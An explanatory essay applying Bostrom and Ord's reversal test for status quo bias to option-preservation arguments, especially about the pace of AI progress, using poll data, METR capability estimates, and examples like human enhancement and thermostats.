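# The reversal test applied to arguments for keeping options open

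## Status quo bias, option value and the problem the test addresses

The reversal test checks whether someone favours the present state of things for good reasons or merely because it is the present state. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed it in *The Reversal Test*, published in the journal *Ethics*, for a dispute about raising human intelligence, but it is useful wherever people could raise or lower some quantity, such as the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a person says that faster AI progress would be bad because it would close off choices that people may want later, and that slower progress would also be bad because medicines and other benefits would arrive late. Neither claim is foolish, but together they commit the person to the view that the current pace is better than a faster or slower one, or at least that nobody should try to change it. Bostrom and Ord argue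 that the person should give a reason for this view.

A fair number of people hold something close to this position. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026. A quarter of them said that AI was developing at about the right pace, while 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly. The test bears on that quarter, though some of them may have meant only that they had no strong opinion. Those who answered "too quickly" or "too slowly" still have to argue for their view, but they do not face the suspicion that the test raises, because they have named a direction in which they expect improvement. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, 27% of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey also called that year's pace appropriate. Approving of whatever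 the current pace happens to be would be a sign of bias, but two surveys of such different groups cannot establish that anyone does this.

### Uncertainty about prediction and about evaluation

Bostrom and Ord start from the difficulty of judging an enhancement's overall consequences, which would exist even without bias. They imagine a medically safe and affordable way of enhancing human intelligence, and assume for simplicity that scientists understand its immediate biological effects. Nobody can predict its long-run social, cultural and political consequences, and even if somebody could list them all, it might still be hard to say whether they were good on balance. A society of cleverer people might cure more diseases but also invent worse weapons, and its members might be more competitive and more easily bored. People who agreed on all these effects could still disagree about whether they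 were good overall.

Important decisions normally involve this double uncertainty. People who marry or back a major social reform have no scientific way to calculate the odds of success, yet some marriages and some reforms are wiser than others. People rely on intuitive judgement alongside whatever evidence they have, and a bias can distort that judgement even in a well-informed person. Bostrom and Ord conclude that removing a strong bias will sometimes improve a judgement more than gathering many more facts would. Their test therefore checks the intuitions people use when forecasts are unavailable, and does not itself predict outcomes.

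Such a check has to work on both sides of a dispute. Supporters of enhancement suspected their opponents of a bias against new things, and Bostrom and Ord admit that the opponents could accuse the supporters of a bias towards them in return. Trading such accusations does not settle the dispute. People who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to advance more slowly could easily have the same argument, and there too the long-run effects are hard to predict and evaluate.

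The test also applies only to judgements about consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open that some moral rules might forbid an act whatever its results. The test therefore does not address the claim that building a certain kind of machine is wrong in itself.

### The terms

*Status quo bias* is an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state. A tenant leaves the furniture where the last tenant put it, and after a month insists that no other arrangement would work as well. If the sofa had stood against the opposite wall, the tenant would have defended that arrangement instead. The error is to judge one option better than another because it is already in place. Acting on fondness for what one has can be sensible, as when someone keeps a chipped mug out of affection.

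The *default* is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing, and it can differ from the present state. If a bath is half full and the tap is running, the default is that it overflows. Bostrom and Ord note that people use "status quo" for both the present state and the default. This ambiguity causes problems in discussions of AI, where one has to separate the *level* (how capable AI systems are) from the *pace* (how fast that level rises). "Leaving things as they are" may mean holding the level where it is today, which would take a great deal of intervention, or letting it keep rising at today's pace.

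*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. For example, a patient may refuse a pill that carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a serious reaction, and accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of the same injury from the disease, because the reaction would feel like the patient's own doing. Omission bias favours inaction, whereas status quo bias favours the existing state of affairs, which can take action to preserve. Keeping the running bath at its present water level, for instance, requires turning off the tap.

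A *local optimum* is a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. For example, the amount of salt in a soup is a local optimum if a little more would spoil the soup and a little less would leave it bland. A cook who has tasted the soup has grounds for saying this, while a guest who hasn't tasted it would have none, even if the guest happened to be right. A local optimum need not be the best value overall, since the soup might be better still with much less salt and some lemon.

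*Option value* is the value of being able to choose later instead of committing now. For example, a traveller who does not know when a meeting will end pays extra for a refundable train ticket. The extra money may have been well spent even if the meeting ends on time and the traveller never uses the refund. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that is currently too expensive to extract. Owning the land lets the investor mine the gold if the cost falls.

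The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the concept of option value in 1964, and *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), a paper from Michigan State University, summarizes the work that followed. Later research traced Weisbrod's option value to people's dislike of risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher derived a different kind, which exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk, as long as that person will learn something while waiting. *Quasi-option value* is the part of the value of waiting that comes from expected learning. The entry *Option value* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguishes three effects that academic writers have called by that name. The version that depends on learning is usually the relevant one for arguments about keeping options open, because the people who make them nearly always expect to know more later.

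*Irreversibility* is hard to define. People call a tattoo irreversible because it mostly stays, while a bad haircut grows out, but a clinic can fade the tattoo and nobody can get back the weeks they spent with the haircut. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects of an act would fade if people stopped sustaining them, and how far people could undo them by trying. Some acts are more reversible than they seem. MichaelA imagines campaigners who bring an issue to politicians' attention, thinking that doing so is 60% likely to be a good idea and 20% likely to be a bad one. If it proves to be a bad one, they can stop, and other business will gradually push the issue off the agenda.

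Sunstein distinguishes two senses in which people may call an environmental loss irreversible. The loss may remove flexibility that would be useful as knowledge grows, or the thing lost, such as an extinct species, may be different in kind from anything that could compensate for it. Only the first sense leads to a claim about option value. *Foreclosure* is a useful word for this loss of a later choice, because a choice can disappear through waiting as well as through acting.

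### The option-preservation argument

An option-preservation argument recommends a course of action because it leaves more choices, or more valuable ones, available later. The general argument is that the future is uncertain, we will know more later, and we can reverse only one of the two courses before us, so we should take that one. MichaelA, who reports often hearing such arguments and also making them, adds that people use them even against acts they would think good if now were the only chance to act, which shows how strong the arguments are.

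The option-preservation argument appeals to people who think that nobody can know long-run effects, because it seems to let them recommend a course without predicting its distant results. They do not have to decide whether a world with very capable AI would be a good one, only that some course leaves the decision to people who will be better informed. Their ignorance then looks like a reason for choosing that course. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies the argument to humanity as a whole. He argues that if we are deeply unsure what our ultimate aims should be, there is great option value in preserving humanity's ability to find out and to steer accordingly.

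But the premises themselves include forecasts that knowledge will improve, that the choice will still be available when it does, and that whoever then makes it will choose well. MichaelA argues that delay can be better than acting now only if we expect to be better informed later or expect the act itself to have become more beneficial. Otherwise we would face the same decision, or a worse one, with the same information. MichaelA thinks the first expectation is usually correct, though to very different degrees in different cases, and the second is more often wrong than right. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post about space colonisation, disputes the forecast about who will choose. If indifferent or malicious agents end up making the choice, having kept it open will not prevent the harm they do.

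A deeper problem is the premise that we can reverse one course and not the other. Sunstein points out that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A government that delays an oil project by five years can still drill afterwards, but people will have gone without the oil in years when they would otherwise have had it. The same holds for a delayed medicine, and for a law that has enough votes this year but will not have them next year. Waiting changes the future permanently, just as acting does. Sunstein made a similar argument against the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against a possible harm before science has proved it. He wrote in *Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on every side, so anyone who tried to be cautious about all of them would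 be barred from every step, "including no step at all".

The argument for keeping options open can still have merit, but anyone making it has to do more than call one course reversible and the other irreversible. They have to compare which choices each course would foreclose, how likely that is, how much those choices matter, and how hard they would be to recover. Either course may close off options. The OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that a project's costs can be as irreversible as its benefits, and mentions money sunk in fishing fleets that have no other use.

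Maintaining the status quo does not always keep options open. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium "to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. In Sunstein's discussion of climate change ten years earlier, however, preserving flexibility required intervention, a policy for which he used the slogan "act, then learn". The status quo was continued emissions, and this foreclosed choices. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waited for better evidence before cutting emissions might find that the cheap remedies were gone. An appeal to open options can thus support or oppose change, depending on the facts, and a person who always finds that it supports the status quo should ask why.

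### The test and the order of the steps

The reversal test applies to someone who judges that raising a quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too. That person must explain why changing the quantity cannot improve our position, a duty called the *burden of justification*. If they give no good explanation, others have reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord say explicitly that people can often meet this burden. They had mainly human enhancement in mind, but they thought the test could in principle apply to any continuous quantity. The EA Forum also recommends it well beyond applied ethics.

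"It keeps our options open" is one of the explanations that a person might offer. Whether it succeeds is a real question, because it can be a sound reason or a respectable name for the preference under suspicion. The person who opposed both faster and slower AI progress illustrates the difficulty. If faster progress is bad because it forecloses choices, then slower progress should, for that same reason, be better than the present pace. The person resists this by pointing to delayed medicines, which is a different kind of cost, and now has to say why the two considerations happen to balance at today's pace and not somewhat above or below it. There may be a good answer, and finding out takes several steps:

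1. State the claim in full: which course keeps which choices open, for whom, and until when.
2. Name the quantity at issue and ask about a small change in each direction.
3. If both changes seem bad, ask for the reasons for staying put and judge whether they hold.
4. Work out what waiting is worth, counting the choices that lapse during the wait along with those that it protects.
5. Check for omission bias, by asking whether the verdict depends on harm from action seeming worse than harm from inaction.
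6. Run the double reversal test, a two-stage thought experiment in which an outside factor first pushes the quantity away from its present value and later vanishes.

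## Choosing the quantity and running the simple test

People usually state an option-preservation argument briefly, saying that we should leave AI progress as it is because that keeps our options open. They might mean that doing so will let governments decide in five years, when they know more, whether anyone should build much more capable systems. This longer version specifies the choice, who will make it and when. But "as it is" could still mean several things, and to run the reversal test we must first name one quantity that can go up or down.

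### Three ways for AI progress to stay unchanged

An index of AI capability might stand at 100 after gaining 5 points the year before last and 10 points last year. Someone who wants AI progress to stay unchanged could mean that the level, the pace or the growth of the pace should stay constant.

| What stays constant | Index after one, two and three years | What the policy requires | Small changes to ask about |
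|---|---|---|---|
| The level | 100, 100, 100 | Developers stop making more capable systems | Withdrawing the best current systems, or allowing slightly better ones |
| The pace | 110, 120, 130 | Developers gain 10 points a year, and somebody restrains them if they could go faster | A gain of 9 or 11 points a year |
| The growth of the pace | 120, 160, 240 | Developers carry on, and the yearly gain keeps doubling | A yearly gain that grows slightly less or slightly more than that |

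A ban on more capable systems would preserve the status quo in the first row and would be a drastic change in the third. People can easily switch rows during an argument. Someone might reject a ban because it would interfere with normal progress, and then reject acceleration because today's systems are capable enough. They would be trying to preserve the pace of progress in the first case and the current level of capability in the second.

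The doubling in this example resembles a recent finding about Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal research. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, and two of its cautions: the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

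METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the estimate closely. The result also depends on which models one counts. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looks only at released models can argue that the rate has not changed, apart from a jump with the Mythos model. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

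If the estimate is roughly right, the pace at Anthropic nearly doubled between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Someone who called the current pace about right at both times could be consistent if "about right" covers a wide range, or if the best pace rose because developers got better at making their systems safe. But they should be able to say which of these they believe.

The unit matters too. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. In the original chart this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate a horizon of one hour becomes eight hours after a year and 64 hours after two. The pace is constant at three doublings a year,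 but the gain in hours rises from 7 in the first year to 56 in the second. Someone who asks for "the same pace" after the first year could therefore mean a horizon of either 64 hours or 15 hours at the end of the second.

Even in a fixed unit, the doubling time depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for recent ones went up. A doubling time of 109 days implies roughly tenfold growth in a year, and 89 days implies roughly seventeenfold. A further update followed in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update found continued exponential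 gains on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real research inside companies than the charts suggest. He adds that at OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He and METR could both be right, since they measure different kinds of work.

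Running the reversal test doesn't require settling these disputes, but both of its questions must be about the same quantity. Suppose a woman opposes faster AI progress because she is thinking of systems that break into computers, and opposes slower progress because she is thinking of systems that help find medicines. She wants less of one capability and more of another, so she isn't claiming that any single quantity is at its best value, and the test's challenge doesn't apply to her. If the two capabilities can't be separated in practice because the same general models have both, she has to answer both questions again about a single quantity.

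### The present value and the default

Anyone who has named the quantity still has to say whether "the status quo" means its present value or the default, which is the value it will have if nobody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord distinguish these meanings, but the two hardly differ in their main example, because average intelligence will stay roughly the same for some time without intervention. They diverge when something else is changing the quantity, and Bostrom and Ord use that difference in the double reversal test, with a story about poisoned drinking water.

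AI companies keep training new models, so the quantity rises unless someone stops them. By default, the pace may rise too. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though METR had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and was not confident in its conclusion.

The default also depends on who is deciding. If a government does nothing, companies go on developing AI, but if a company's researchers stop working, its own models stay as they are while its rivals' models improve. So a government can call regulation an intervention in progress, though the company's engineers intervene every day to produce that progress, and neither description makes a policy better or worse.

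The way a change is described can affect how people judge it. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown among the leading AI companies. Suppose the companies agreed to return to the rate of progress of early 2025. A supporter could call this restoring the normal pace, and a critic could call it cutting the normal pace in half. Somebody with status quo bias might accept the plan under the first description and reject it under the second, even though the plan is the same. To guard against this, one can write down the quantity, the unit and the starting value before asking whether a change would be good, and keep to them afterwards.

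### The test and the case of human intelligence

The test starts from a proposed change that someone thinks would have bad overall consequences, and then turns to a change in the opposite direction. A person who rejects both has, in the words of Bostrom and Ord, to "explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". (A parameter here is simply a quantity that could have had another value, and Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the wording needs modifying.)

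The test concerns the overall consequences of a change. Nearly every change has some bad effects, so naming one is not enough to pass. Failing the test is only a reason to suspect status quo bias, because a person may be unbiased but unable to explain their view, or biased but still correct.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to the safe and affordable enhancement of human intelligence. Critics of enhancement feared, among other things, that the enhanced might oppress everyone else and that parents might become less accepting of their children. Others doubted that enhancement would bring any benefit. Søren Holm asked what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everybody could go there, and Kean Birch argued that if all parents made their children more intelligent, no child would gain an advantage.

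The reversed question is whether it would be good to lower people's intelligence by an equally safe method. Hardly anyone thinks it would. But if a small rise and a small fall would both be bad, then human intelligence is already at a local optimum, and the critics have to explain why.

The argument about Eton and Oxford is especially vulnerable to this question. If intelligence is valuable only for getting ahead of other people, then lowering everybody's intelligence equally would do no harm, just as raising it equally would do no good. Someone who thinks the general loss would be a disaster must believe that intelligence has some other benefit, perhaps helping people to cure diseases or understand the world. That benefit would presumably grow if intelligence rose. The critic can still argue that it would grow too little to outweigh the harms, but can no longer say that there would be no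 benefit.

The reversal test also applies to fears about inequality. Suppose only the wealthy could afford the treatment. Bostrom and Ord ask whether society would be better if the wealthy instead suffered slight brain damage, which would narrow the gap. Few people would welcome this, so anyone who opposes the treatment because it would widen the gap has to explain why the intelligence of the wealthy is best where it is. A critic might reply that taxes would reduce inequality with less harm than brain damage. That is a fair point, but it also suggests that taxes might deal with the inequality the treatment creates.

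### Why an optimum would be a coincidence

Let *V*(*x*) be how good the overall consequences are when the quantity has the value *x*. If the curve is smooth, a small change *h* alters the goodness by about *h* × *V*′(*x*), where *V*′(*x*) is the slope of the curve at *x*. So wherever the slope is not zero, a small change in one direction would make things better if the opposite change would make them worse. The test relies on this fact, because someone who rejects both changes is claiming that the current value is exactly at a local peak of the curve.

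Bostrom and Ord illustrate this with a wavy curve with arrows marking its few hilltops. Almost all the other points lie on a slope, so it would be a surprising coincidence if a quantity's present value were at one of those hilltops. There may be an explanation for the coincidence, and the test requires people to give it.

The size of the change matters. Suppose a thermostat runs from 10 to 30 degrees and is set to 20. Suppose also that the ideal temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and that the room becomes less comfortable the further it is from the ideal, equally in both directions. One degree warmer and one degree colder are both worse only if the ideal is between 19.5 and 20.5, which has a 5% probability. Ten degrees warmer and ten degrees colder are both worse if the ideal is between 15 and 25, which has a 50% probability. Rejecting both changes therefore commits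 someone to an unlikely claim when the changes are small, but to quite an ordinary one when they are large.

Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test tends to be less conclusive when the proposed change is very large. A wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

Debates about AI are often about large changes. It is fairly easy to defend the view that doubling the pace of AI progress and halving it would both be bad, but much harder to say the same of speeding it up or slowing it down by 5%. Nobody can yet measure the pace finely enough to have seen what a 5% difference does, since METR's estimate of how much the pace has risen at one company ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

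### The possible answers

Many people escape the challenge because they favour a change in one direction. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents should be open to what they have not chosen in their children. The quantity here is parents' control over what their children will be like. Parents already have a good deal of it, through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, embryo screening, diet and upbringing. If Sandel thought that both more and less control would be bad, he would have to explain why today's amount is right. But he seems to think that parents should have less control than they have now, so Bostrom and Ord say his view may pass the test.

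Passing the test means only that Sandel doesn't seem to favour the present amount of parental control just because it is the present amount. He could still be wrong, and less control might be a mistake, but other arguments would have to show that.

A harder case is *Beyond Therapy*, a report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed doubts about extending the healthy human life span. The council also raised the reversed question of whether people already lived too long. It then said that it did not want shorter lives and did not regard the present average as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both a longer and a shorter maximum life span would be worse, it should give a convincing argument. They would have liked to know whether the members, on reflection, would have preferred shorter lives, judged the present span exactly right or favoured longer lives.

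The council may have had a better answer than this suggests, because it wrote of possible problems with *substantially* longer lives. One can consistently think that five more healthy years would be good and that two hundred more would be bad. On that view, the best life span is somewhat longer than today's, and the test reveals no error. Asking first about a small change would have shown this.

Occasionally a person might think that a change in either direction would be an improvement. The present value would then be a local minimum, which is as rare as a local maximum. We could ask this person for a reason too, since they may simply be attracted to change. Bostrom and Ord designed their test to detect only a preference for the status quo, but the same observation about curves applies to a preference for change.

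Other people will say that they do not know whether either change would be good. They have not claimed that the present value is best, so the test does not yet count against them. It can count against them later if they act as confidently as if they had made that claim.

Some people change their minds when they hear the reversed question. This is some evidence that status quo bias affected their original judgement, and it would be stronger evidence if they remembered relying on the thought that things are fine as they are. But people also change their minds because a question reminds them of a benefit they had overlooked, or because they feel embarrassed at having no answer ready. Bostrom and Ord therefore go too far when they reason that, since the test removes status quo bias, a changed judgement must have been affected by it.

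### Where optima are common

The argument about coincidence assumes that the present value was picked blindly from the whole range, which is often false. Bostrom and Ord themselves mention the ratio of heart size to body size in humans. Natural selection would have worked against bad ratios, so the average ratio is probably at or near a local optimum, and anyone who says that the average heart is too large or too small has the burden of proof. Deliberate adjustment can have the same effect. If a stallholder has tried higher and lower prices for years and kept the one that earned most, it is no coincidence that either a rise or a cut would now reduce the takings.

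In such cases one has to ask what the process was selecting for. The stallholder's price is best for the stallholder, and customers might well be better off with a lower one. AI companies also adjust their research spending based on their expected earnings and what their rivals are doing. This could bring the pace of progress close to what suits the companies, but that wouldn't show that it suits everybody else. The process also needs time. If the pace at a leading company nearly doubled within a year, we can infer little about the new pace from any careful adjustment of the old one.

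This may explain why, as Bostrom and Ord note in another footnote, the reversal test sometimes seems less persuasive about economic policy than about changes to human beings. They suggest that status quo bias is weaker in economic matters, perhaps because people have more experience thinking about economic changes. Another explanation is that governments have raised and lowered taxes many times and seen some of the results, so existing rates are more likely to be near an optimum, or at least near a political compromise that people have reasons to keep. Both explanations may be partly true.

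Sometimes a quantity has a built-in optimum. If someone is exactly as well off as the average member of society, making that person either better or worse off reduces equality. Bostrom and Ord admit that equality is at a local optimum with respect to such a person, and that this limits how well the test can address objections about inequality.

An optimum can also lie at the end of the range, where the quantity can move in only one direction. The number of smallpox cases in the world, for example, is zero. A health minister who opposes any increase need not explain why a decrease would also be bad, because no decrease is possible. The slope at an end point does not have to be zero, so the argument about coincidence does not apply there.

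The choice of quantity matters for people who want a complete halt to AI progress. If the quantity is the pace of progress, they pass the test, because they think slower is better all the way down to zero, which is the end of the range if we leave aside the possibility of losing capabilities. If it is the level of capability, a halt would keep it at today's value, and we can ask why a slightly lower or higher level would not be better. They may reply that a lower level would be better but is impossible to return to, since nobody can recall models that thousands of people have already downloaded. Or they may think that today's systems do more good than harm and that the next ones would not, in which case they have to explain why the balance changes at today's level. Who has to give a reason can thus depend on the quantity, so both sides should agree on it before either accuses the other of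 bias.

### Quantities that do not move alone

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to naming a quantity at all. In his view, a human being is not a collection of parameters, each at its best value or not, that can be improved separately. How people think is tied to how they live and what they care about, and all of this changes over history. He therefore accuses Bostrom and Ord of a false dichotomy, since they seem to make us choose between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement, and he accepts neither. He says the situation people are in is "not optimal but it is all that we have got", and he wants ethical debate to start from there.

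Part of this objection is mistaken. *V*(*x*) is meant to include all the consequences of changing *x*, including its effects on schools, friendships and people's sense of what is worthwhile, so the test doesn't require everything else to stay fixed. Bostrom and Ord also allow more than two positions, since they accept that the cost or risk of a change can justify keeping *x* at its current value even when another value would be better.

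But the simple test, applied to one quantity at a time, can miss improvements when quantities depend on one another. Raising only the oven temperature burns a loaf and shortening only the baking time leaves it raw, but doing both may make it better. Suppose that the quality of the loaf is −*x*² − *y*² + 3*xy*, where *x* is the rise in temperature and *y* is the cut in baking time, both in suitable units. Changing either quantity alone by one unit, up or down, lowers the quality from 0 to −1, but raising the temperature and cutting the time by one unit each increases it to +1. A baker who says that the temperature is best left alone is right that changing only the temperature would make the loaf worse, even though there is a better way to bake.

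We can often fix this by testing several changes together. Bostrom and Ord say that the test could in principle compare each pair of policies, and they consider allowing an enhancement along with measures to make it affordable for everyone. Similarly, we could test faster AI progress with more spending on safety research, and then slower progress with less spending. But there are many possible combinations, and someone has to think of the good one. When people reject both directions of a single change, it helps to ask what else would have to change to make one of them attractive.

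Nordmann's remark about history raises a more fundamental problem. If enhancement would change people's values, we may have no fixed standard for judging its results better or worse, and *V* would not be a single curve. But anyone who says that lower intelligence would be bad is already using some standard, and the test only involves applying it in the other direction as well. The test doesn't apply to people who refuse to rank the outcomes at all, but they can no longer claim that enhancement would have bad consequences. That refusal is hard to defend for a small change, which would leave most of people's values in place.

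Nordmann also complains that the test reverses the usual burden of proof. He argues that people who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that the threat was real, whereas Bostrom and Ord demand a justification from those who decline to prepare for an unknown future. He compares this to creationists who want equal treatment for their doctrine because evolutionary biologists cannot offer absolute proof. The comparison is unfair, because the test requires only a good reason, and biologists have plenty of those. He is right, though, that nobody owes an answer merely for declining to discuss a proposal; the burden arises when someone asserts that change in both directions would be bad.

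His broader worry was that talk of remote possibilities distracts people from current technology. One of his examples in 2007 was Bostrom's suggestion that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. That example is much less convincing now that researchers measure the pace of AI progress and governments argue about it, whether or not such systems arrive by then. The worry is still a reasonable objection to thought experiments about technologies that nobody knows how to build.

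### How much a failure to give a reason proves

Bostrom and Ord say that failing the test gives us reason to suspect bias, but they do not say how much reason. We can illustrate the answer with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose that 100 people reject change in both directions, 40 of them because of status quo bias. When asked for a good reason, 36 of the 40 biased people (90%) and 18 of the 60 unbiased people (30%) cannot give one. So 54 people fail the test, and 36 of them, or about 67%, are biased, compared with 40% of the whole group. Of the 46 people who do give a good reason, only 4, or about 9%, are biased, so passing the test is stronger evidence that a person is unbiased than failing it is that they are biased.

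Now suppose that most people cannot state their reasons on the subject, so that 60% of the unbiased people fail too. Then 36 unbiased and 36 biased people fail, and the probability that someone who fails is biased is only 50%. Failure is still evidence of bias, but it is weak evidence.

Unfortunately, the second case may be closer to the subjects for which Bostrom and Ord proposed the test, where people have to rely on intuition. On such subjects a thoughtful person may well have a sound judgement but no argument to support it. An experienced nurse sometimes senses in this way that a patient is about to get worse. But nurses find out within days whether they were right, and nobody has had comparable practice at judging the effects of enhancing a whole population or changing the pace of AI progress. An unexplained intuition on those subjects deserves less trust than the nurse's, even if the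 person who has it is free of status quo bias.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 40%. With a starting figure of 10%, failure under the first set of assumptions would raise the probability of bias only to 25%. There is good evidence, however, that the starting figure should not be close to zero. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey that offered two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred the combination they already had and 5.7% preferred the other group's, although it was cheaper. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep what they had and 5.8% preferred the reliable supply. The survey shows how strongly people can favour what they are used to, but it does not measure what share of judgements about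 AI or enhancement comes from the same preference.

Finally, the person who decides whether a reason is good enough is often an opponent of whoever gave it. Bostrom and Ord constructed four replies on behalf of the critics of enhancement, judged that none succeeded, and held that the charge of bias stands unless the critics can pass the test in some other way. A judge who is too strict will fail unbiased people along with biased ones. If 90% of each group failed, the probability of bias after a failure would be 40%, the same as before the test.

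## Judging the reasons given for staying put

A person who rejects change in both directions can answer the reversal test in two ways. They can argue that the present value is better than the values around it, or admit that another value would be better but argue that getting there would be too burdensome or too dangerous. Bostrom and Ord reject the four replies they wrote for the critics of enhancement, but they explain when each would succeed. "It keeps our options open" needs the same treatment, because it is a good reason only under some conditions.

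### Adaptation by evolution

Of the four replies, only the one about evolution depends on the present value being best. It works for the ratio of heart size to body size. For it to work elsewhere, Bostrom and Ord say, the quantity must do the same job and involve the same trade-offs today as it did for our ancestors in the Pleistocene, the long period of ice ages in which humans evolved. Evolution must also have had enough time to find the best value, and the quantity must affect our well-being now in the way it affected our ancestors' reproduction.

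Bostrom and Ord argue that human intelligence does not meet these conditions. Nobody on the savanna needed to read or do arithmetic. A larger brain used scarce food and a larger head made birth more dangerous, but food is now easy to get in wealthy countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Some useful traits might require several mutations at once, which may never have occurred together. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which has sometimes included a capacity for cruelty. These points remove one reason for thinking that the present level of intelligence is best, though they don't prove that people should be cleverer.

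People's reluctance to change things has an evolutionary history, unlike the pace of AI progress. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends that reluctance as inherited caution. People have never been able to foresee all the indirect effects of a change, so it was generally safer to keep to what had worked before, and evolution left them uneasy about departing from custom. Janhonen concludes that people who cannot say why they want to leave something alone are not necessarily mistaken.

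This is a reasonable warning against treating every unexplained preference as an error. But Janhonen concedes that the instinct can go wrong in particular cases, and that people should rely on systematic reasoning for subjects they did not evolve to deal with, such as macroeconomics. AI progress is surely another such subject. Janhonen also describes the instinct as a caution that favours slow change over rapid change. If so, someone who trusts it and thinks AI is advancing rapidly has a reason to want a slower pace rather than to defend the current one.

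### The cost of changing over

Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American customary units, but the United States may be right to keep its miles and pounds because replacing them would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord accept this as a good reply to the reversal test. Americans can give this reply and still agree that their present system is not the best one.

The trouble of making a change weakens the argument about coincidence. In the earlier example, a thermostat is set to 20 degrees on a dial from 10 to 30. If getting up to adjust it is as unpleasant as spending the evening two degrees away from the ideal, it makes sense to leave the dial alone whenever the ideal is between 18 and 22. The probability of that is 20%, compared with a 5% probability that one degree warmer and one degree colder would both be less comfortable.

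A fixed cost also limits what we can learn by asking about small changes. If discomfort rises evenly with distance from the ideal temperature, nobody should get up to move the dial one degree, however cold the room is. A person can therefore have a good reason to reject small changes in both directions even when the present value is far from the best one. When someone cites a fixed cost, we should also ask about a larger change, such as turning the dial up five degrees.

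The cost of changing justifies staying put only if it outweighs the benefits, and a society usually pays that cost once while the benefits continue. A change that costs 100 and brings in 5 a year breaks even after 20 years. Bostrom and Ord admit that schools might have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children, but point out that schools often do this for trivial reasons. They contrast intelligence with height. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit to compensate, so it is reasonable to leave average height alone.

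Changing the pace of AI progress would burden governments and companies, which might have to pass laws or reorganise research, and this can be a reason to leave the pace alone. But progress itself also burdens schools and employers, which have to adapt to each new generation of systems. They would have more adapting to do each year at a faster pace and less at a slower one. Someone who opposes acceleration because society needs time to adjust has therefore also given a reason for slowing down.

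### Risk

People may also stay put because they do not know what a change would bring. Bostrom and Ord illustrate this with a society that knows its present position is not the best but does not know which of two possible curves it is on. A small step would improve things on one curve and worsen them on the other, so it may still be wise not to move.

Whether a society should take an uncertain step depends on the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their probabilities. If a step has an 80% chance of gaining 1 unit of value and a 20% chance of losing 10, its expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the society should stay where it is. If the possible loss is only 2 units and the probabilities are the same, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, and it should take the step. Uncertainty alone is no reason to stay, because the results could also be much better than expected.

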